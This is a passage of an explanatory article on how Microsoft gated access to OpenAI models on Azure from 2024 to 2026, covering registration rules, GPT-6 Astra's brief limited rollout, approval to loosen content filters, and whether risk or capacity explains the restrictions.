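Around the same time, Microsoft began restricting individual models. In August 2024, it let customers test GPT-4o without applying, on a web page called the early access playground. Instead, it locked the default content filters, kept abuse monitoring on for everyone, and limited each subscription to ten requests a minute.

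The next month, Microsoft offered OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in the playground, this time requiring registration. From October, approved customers could build the two models into their own software. The table lists these restrictions, later ones, and the earlier one on GPT-4.

| Announced | Model | Condition | When Microsoft lifted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Separate application | September 2023 |
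| September 2024 | o1-preview | Registration | Still closed to new customers in March 2025 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | Registration | By February 2025, for Global deployments |
| December 2024 | o1 | Registration | March 2025 |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | Registration | March 2025 |
| March 2025 | computer-use-preview | Separate application, even for customers approved for other restricted models | Unknown |
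| April 2025 | GPT-image-1 | Application | Unknown |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Registration, except for customers with access to o3 | After early October 2025 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | Registration, except for customers with access to models such as GPT-5 | Unknown |
| October 2025 | GPT-image-1-mini | Application | Unknown |
| December 2025 | GPT-image-1.5 | Application | Unknown |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "Limited Access Program" | By 14 September 2026 |

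The changelog records new restrictions more reliably than their removal. Autotaker's comparison shows that on 7 March 2025, Microsoft deleted the application links for o1 and o3-mini from its model documentation and wrote that access was "no longer restricted". The changelog has no entry for this. It also omits some restrictions. The April 2025 entry for the reasoning model o3 doesn't mention an application, but Brady's August roundup refers to customers who already had "o3 access" and so didn't need to apply for GPT-5.

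Microsoft required registration for the full GPT-5 but not for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano or GPT-5-chat. According to Brady, it also restricted the newest version of its model router, which chooses a model for each prompt. Microsoft presumably did this to stop customers from reaching GPT-5 through the router without approval.

In October 2025, Microsoft was still reviewing applications for access to GPT-5. According to an undated answer on Microsoft's support forum, access to GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is not restricted. The answer also mentions GPT-5.5, so it probably dates from spring 2026 or later, but Microsoft could have lifted the restriction months before that.

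Approval for one reasoning model often carried over to the next. Customers with access to o1-preview automatically joined the waitlist for o1, access to o3 was enough for GPT-5, and access to GPT-5 was enough for GPT-5-Codex. But everyone had to apply for computer-use-preview, a model that can operate software on a user's behalf, whatever approvals they already had.

"Generally available" describes a model's release stage, so customers still have to check for an application form before assuming they can use it. Microsoft used the phrase for GPT-5-Codex while requiring registration. Customers seem to have needed approval for GPT-5.4 too, although *Introducing GPT-5.4 in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) announced it as generally available on 5 March.

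### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

The US government delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI launched the model on 26 June 2026 as a preview for about 20 companies, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited access at the government's request. The Trump administration then approved a broad launch, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft (2026) made GPT-5.6 generally available in all 28 of its existing global regions on 9 July, the day of that launch. Most Azure customers had waited about two weeks for the government's decision.

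The next restriction came through Microsoft's own access program. Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a launch post on the Azure blog, exists in two versions. In the first, published on 3 September, Microsoft announced that Astra was rolling out through the "Microsoft Foundry Limited Access Program" and would reach more "participating customers" over the coming days. Microsoft didn't explain in that version who could participate or how to join. According to futurework.blog's *GPT-6 Astra in Microsoft Foundry* (2026), a customer who looked for the model right after the announcement didn't have it yet.

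By 14 September, Microsoft had rewritten the post to announce that Astra was "generally available for all customers", so the restricted stage lasted eleven days at most. Microsoft changed the title and web address but kept the original publication date, so a reader of the new version could easily conclude that Astra had been open to everyone from the start. The summary stored with the post still has the old wording about limited access.

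OpenAI staged its own launch similarly. According to its announcement, it gave Astra to selected organisations first and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users, its API, Azure and Amazon's cloud within days. Microsoft may have been following that schedule.

Two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, followed on 22 September, when *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) presented them alongside Astra. On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) made GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol generally available, apparently without a limited release first. Customers could choose from the first day to keep processing within the US, the EU or the Asia-Pacific region.

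### Cyber and biological capabilities

Microsoft made Astra available quickly for a model with such strong hacking skills. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Astra reached the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its system for rating dangerous capabilities. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, then built working attacks on them.

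Neither version of Microsoft's Astra post sets a condition for cybersecurity work. The June 2026 access page has no separate rule for cyber or biological capabilities either, although Microsoft could apply one when reviewing an application for a restricted model.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a special programme for developers and security teams, and announces a limited preview of a model for cyber work. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published an equivalent for Azure, so a security team that wants fewer refusals for legitimate work has no obvious place to apply. Microsoft's code of conduct still applies to everyone, and any refusals that OpenAI trains into a model should work on Azure too.

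### Approval to change safety settings

Customers with access to a model control only some of its safety settings. They can adjust the filter thresholds themselves, and autotaker's comparison shows that Microsoft extended this option to all Azure OpenAI models, including o1-preview and o1-mini, in February 2025. But customers need approval to turn a filter partly or fully off, or to get modified abuse monitoring.

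Most customers can't apply to loosen the filters beyond the standard settings. In July 2024, Microsoft accepted applications only from "managed" customers and partners, those with a Microsoft account team, and it also restricted the uses it would approve. By that December, its instructions on filters included this note: "At this time, it is not possible to become a managed customer." A small developer with a project like Vanjara's, which involved classifying offensive content, could set the filters to block only high-severity material but could not apply to loosen them further.

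By June 2026, Microsoft also accepted applications from customers in an "eligible program". This may have let some smaller organisations apply, but Microsoft doesn't name the programmes on its access page.

Having an account team is an odd test of whether a customer can safely work without filters. A large retailer might pass it with no good reason to turn the filters off, and the test might exclude customers with an excellent reason, such as a small charity studying online abuse. But an account team knows who the customer is and can follow up if something goes wrong, which makes a risky exception easier to supervise.

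### Why Microsoft restricts access

Microsoft gives risk as its reason, presenting the limits on both copies of the access page as part of its commitment to responsible AI. This fits computer-use-preview well, since a model that can click and type can do damage that a chatbot can't, and it fits the image models, which people can use to make deceptive pictures. A shortage of computing power would not easily explain why Microsoft restricted even GPT-image-1-mini, a smaller and cheaper version.

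Risk is a less convincing explanation for restricting the reasoning models. When Microsoft restricted o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, it described the series as "some of the most robust models available" because of OpenAI's new safety training. It opened o1 to everyone less than three months after its release, without citing new safety evidence in the documentation. It would also have been strange to open Astra within eleven days if danger had been the main concern.

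Scarce capacity fits these cases better. Microsoft said in a support forum answer about GPT-5.4 that new models usually start in a few regions and spread as capacity and technical checks allow. o1-preview started in one region, and o1 and GPT-5 in two each. Microsoft also did not restrict the smaller versions of GPT-5, as one would expect if it was rationing computing power. GPT-5-chat is a partial exception because Brady lists it at the same price per token as the restricted GPT-5. But a reasoning model can write thousands of extra tokens before it answers, so GPT-5 could still use far more capacity per request than GPT-5-chat.

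Usage limits are further evidence of rationing. When Microsoft lifted the restriction on o1 and o3-mini in March 2025, its documentation still listed a limit of zero tokens per minute for the whole series on subscriptions billed monthly to a credit card, according to autotaker's comparison. These customers no longer had to apply for the models, but they couldn't use them under the standard limits.

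That could also reflect commercial priority. Large customers bring in more revenue, and Microsoft has openly favoured them in some of its rules. It first limited the service to enterprises and partners, and later reserved the safety exemptions mostly for managed customers. But it has never said that it ranks applicants by spending. A zero limit for card payers could also be a defence against fraud, since someone with a stolen card can quickly open an account and run up a large bill.

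Most of the restrictions on reasoning models are probably due to limited capacity, and most of those on image generation and computer use are probably due to risk. The managed-customer rule seems to serve both supervision and commercial convenience. These are inferences from the pattern of launches, because Microsoft mentions "eligibility criteria" in its notices without listing them.

Microsoft may have good reason to keep some criteria private, since a dishonest applicant could tailor an application to them. But it could at least tell applicants whether a restriction is due to risk or capacity. A company waiting for capacity can delay its product by a few months, while one that Microsoft considers too risky needs to change its plans or find another supplier.
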